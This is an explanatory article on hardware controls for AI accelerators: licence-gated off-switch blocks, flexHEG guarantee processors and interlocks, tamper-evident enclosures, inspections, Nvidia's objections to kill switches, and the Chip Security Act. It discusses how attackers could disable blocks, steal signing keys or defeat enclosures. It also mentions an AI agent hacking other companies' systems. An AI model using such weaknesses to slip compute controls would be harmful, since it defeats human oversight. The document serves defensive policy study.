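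The largest part of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes roughly 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, Petrie rounds this to 40,000 transistors per block. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would amount to

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the chip. That is cheap, although fitting so many blocks between the other circuits could complicate the design work.

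An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the operations they control. Petrie is mainly concerned about a secret project with a $1 billion budget trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, the project would have to disable more than 50 million blocks. Unlocking a handful of chips in a laboratory would not matter much, because nobody can train a leading AI model on so few.

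But if all the blocks have the same design, one flaw could defeat them all, just as a shared cause can disable both channels of a door interlock. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must contain the 50 that the nonce selects. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits for a new licence. That leaves 2^25, or about 34 million, possibilities. If the block allows one attempt per second, trying them all takes about a year.

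### Why a licence is not an emergency stop

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network fault doesn't halt legitimate work. If a licence covers four days of work at full speed and the authoriser stops issuing licences at a random moment, the chip runs for another two days on average. Because the licence allows a fixed number of operations, a chip running at a fifth of full speed would continue for ten days on average.

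An AI agent breaking into other companies' systems could do a lot of damage in two days, so the embedded off-switch can't replace a circuit breaker. It suits the slower problem of a chip held by someone who shouldn't have it.

The blocks also do not detect what the chip is computing, so an accelerator with valid licences can run a dangerous model. Somebody else has to notice the danger and tell the authoriser. Petrie mentions licences for particular models or tasks as future work.

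Petrie describes a design but reports no working chip. Building one would take years and the help of a leading accelerator designer. He earlier proposed a firmware version that could use security hardware chips already have. That would be quicker, but a skilled attacker would have fewer protections to defeat. O'Gara and colleagues call this general approach offline licensing and see it as an option for less trusted users, or for when AI becomes more dangerous.

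Operators of data centres with no outside connection may object to sending out any data. Petrie estimates that the nonces would total about 10 kilobytes, though 10,000 blocks with 128-bit nonces would produce about 160 kilobytes. Either amount is tiny compared with a model's weights, but security staff would still have to check that no other data was sent with the nonces.

### An interlock for data

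Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, have a broader purpose. In a report for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe hardware that would let a developer prove that it was following agreed rules without revealing trade secrets. A rule might limit the amount of computation in a training run or the number of accelerators working together. The full design has three main parts:

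- The **guarantee processor** is a small computer that monitors the accelerator, checks the rules and signs a certificate if the developer has kept to them. Its design would be open to inspection, and nobody could change the rules without the approval of parties named in advance.
- The **secure enclosure** is a physical barrier that reveals tampering or responds to it.
- The **interlock** sits on the path by which data and instructions enter and leave the accelerator. Because there is no other path, the guarantee processor can see all the traffic and, if the rules require it, block it.

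This interlock blocks data but leaves the accelerator fully powered, so the accelerator may continue working on whatever is already in its memory. A large training run would still stall quickly. A technician who assumed a blocked accelerator was unpowered could get an electric shock.

The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate what this would cost on an H100, depending on which connection the interlock guards:

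| Connection | Data per second | Computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its own memory | About 3,000 gigabytes | About 11% |
| Direct links to nearby accelerators | 900 gigabytes | About 3% |
| Route to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5% |

These are rough figures, and circuits made specially for encryption could do the work more efficiently. The easiest option is to put the interlock on the route to the network. Engineers could replace the network card in an existing server, and Amazon already uses its own network cards to keep customers' programs apart. However, large cloud companies have their own network equipment, which would be expensive to replace, and an interlock there would miss data that nearby accelerators send each other over direct links.

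Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting guarantee processors from three different manufacturers and acting only when two agree. This protects against one faulty or dishonest manufacturer better than two safety channels that share a design, but it also gives a saboteur more components to attack.

### How an enclosure detects interference

Parts of a flexHEG system could sit outside the accelerator chip, where an attacker might disconnect them or feed them false data. The enclosure around these parts has to prevent that, or at least reveal it. One method is to run a fine wire mesh through the walls and constantly measure its resistance or capacitance, which changes if a tool breaks or moves the wire. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and rapid changes in temperature. If each sensor can trigger the tamper response by itself, an attacker can't defeat the enclosure by disabling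 just one.

The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. If it protects secrets, it should erase the keys and data. Each accelerator could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that staff investigate any that stop sending it and do not put a compromised chip back to work.

Erasing keys may not stop an adversary from using the chip, because the adversary may not need the old keys. In that case, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before the adversary reaches the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this. Capacitors could send a destructive voltage into the chip, and engineers could add them to existing designs. Antifuses, which are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could change the chip's circuits so that it never works again, but they have to be built into the chip from the start. The most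 experimental option is to put nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperature, on the surface of the chip, though this might create a fire risk in every server that has it.

An enclosure can also protect a key without a battery or active sensors. A *physically unclonable function* derives the key from tiny, random differences between manufactured parts, such as the electrical properties of the mesh. Damaging the mesh changes those properties and destroys the key. But generating the key can take seconds, while active sensors react in about a millisecond. Destroying the key disables the chip only if the chip needs something the key unlocks, such as its firmware. One employee of the manufacturer could leak an unprotected copy of that firmware, which might work on every chip of that type.

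Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic devices in similar ways for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140 and no public report that anyone had broken them, although an older IBM device had failed. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. Nobody outside government seems to know how much each attack would cost, which is the most important missing number for a plan that relies on making attacks too expensive to repeat thousands of times.

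### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Accelerators are harder to enclose than small cryptographic devices, mainly because of heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, roughly as much as a small electric heater, and all of that heat has to pass through a barrier designed to keep tools out. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while one around both needs openings for air or liquid. Designers could fill these openings with metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, or keep the liquid in a closed loop that passes its heat through the barrier wall.

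Repairs are also a problem, because an enclosure is more secure if nobody ever opens it. Suppose that each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year (an illustrative figure). The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%

in an enclosure with eight accelerators and about 98% in one with 72, the number in some current racks. The manufacturer could include spares, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. This is simpler when the accelerators connect through central switches than when they form a grid, where one dead chip interrupts the routes between its neighbours.

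False alarms matter much more if the response destroys the chip. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000 per year. It would lose 100 working chips a year, or $3 million, which a large company could absorb. The loss would be far worse if one event set off many sensors together. For example, a cooling failure that quickly warmed a whole hall might trigger temperature sensors in thousands of enclosures, and a saboteur could cause such a failure on purpose. For a chip in its owner's building, it is therefore usually better to alert a guard than to destroy the chip.

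A battery can also keep the sensors working when the hall loses power, but someone has to decide in advance what the enclosure does when the battery runs out. If it does nothing, an intruder can wait until then to tamper with the chip, but if it disables the chip, a long blackout could ruin every chip on the site.

Petrie's off-switch has a milder version of this problem, because a power failure resets every allowance to zero and each chip then needs new licences before it can work. This would be an advantage after a deliberate shutdown because, like the manual reset on a factory machine, it would prevent anyone from restarting the AI system until the authoriser agreed.

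Designs built into the chip will also take years to matter. Petrie and Aarne guess that changing all the leading accelerators would take 1 to 4 years. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to displace the old one in advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the older chips would remain important until sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. Tamper-evident enclosures could probably come sooner, since they probably need neither a battery nor a way to destroy the chip.

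### A guarded site and a chip in an adversary's hands

At a guarded site, the enclosure only has to reveal tampering, because people there can respond to it. Petrie and Aarne note that an entire data centre can serve as the enclosure, with seals and round-the-clock cameras like those inspectors use for nuclear materials. Aarne argues that many of the electronic checks for such a site already exist, but only as a patchwork, and that governments can't require them until somebody writes precise standards.

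Even imperfect seals can be useful when there are many of them. Suppose that somebody has altered 100 of the 10,000 accelerators at a site, and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they recognise every altered chip they see, the chance that they find none is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

If they recognise only half, it is 0.995^300, or about 22%. A second inspection would reduce that to about 5%.

Sampling works for accelerators because a secret training run needs a large number of them. Somebody has to check every cut-off button on the wall, though, because an attacker may need to alter only one.

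An adversary who has the chip has plenty of time and may not care about leaving traces, and there may be no inspector to find them. Seals that reveal tampering are then useless, and only a design that disables the chip or needs continuing permission has any effect. Such designs are the hardest to build and the most dangerous to legitimate owners if they malfunction, so it makes little sense for a company to prioritise them in its own data centre. A tested breaker and a guard provide most of the same protection there and are available now.

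### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia rejects built-in shutdown controls. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden access. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded with a blog post in August 2025, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025).

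Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would create a single point of failure. Whoever seized control of it could disable equipment around the world, and Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. Nvidia also argues that customers would stop trusting American technology. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a function for erasing a lost phone.

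Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could obtain a key to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the back door undermined users' confidence.

Petrie's design addresses some of the objections to a built-in cut-off. The design is public, so it is not a secret back door, and a licence doesn't give the authoriser the kind of access to the owner's data that the Clipper Chip did. The design also has no "off" command for a hacker to send. Lawmakers could limit the requirement to data-centre accelerators, which would exempt medical scanners.

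The single point of failure remains, however, because thousands of blocks on a chip may all depend on the same few signing keys. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie acknowledges both dangers and proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several independent parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches. With 20 batches of 50,000 chips, for example, one stolen key would expose 50,000 chips instead of a million. However, more backups make the keys easier to steal as well as harder to destroy, and requiring several parties to sign makes it easier for one of them to block everyone's licences.

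Nvidia also has a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but its security argument is still good. The argument is strongest against a switch that covers every chip in the world. Nvidia does not discuss ordinary breakers that the owner controls, and its argument is much weaker against them.

### Does the Chip Security Act require an off-switch?

Congress is close to passing a law on chip security, but no published version would require a shutdown function. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to countries such as China. The first version, from May 2025 (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), would have required exporters to report credible information about tampering and the Secretary of Commerce to assess further mechanisms within a year. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens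 to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that these further mechanisms could reduce a chip's performance or act as a kill switch.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which described it as light regulation that forced companies to add neither location tracking nor remote shutdown. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a similar text for the annual defence bill. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips, which could be any of the following:

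- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for
- a location check in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- another method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The check can show that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it does not stop the chip from working.

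Supporters of the Act have slightly overstated what it does in answering Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. Under Huizenga's June text, nothing may be construed to *direct* the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clearly does not oblige anyone to build a kill switch, but it is not quite a ban. The same text lets the Secretary require enhanced mechanisms later, and a court might have to decide whether these could include a shutdown function.

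The Chip Security Act's duty to report tampering has become weaker. In the March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the final rule "includes" a requirement to report failed checks and evidence of tampering. In the June text, the rule "may include" it. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. This criticism is fair, and a cut-off needs some unannounced tests for the same reason. By Rehman's count, improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

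In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not confirm this. It has since announced that it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are and was previously optional for them.

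According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders cleared the Act in early December 2026 for inclusion in the defence bill, with few changes. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, which Eastland expected to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The June text would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. This record could help officials find the machines in an emergency, but the requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.
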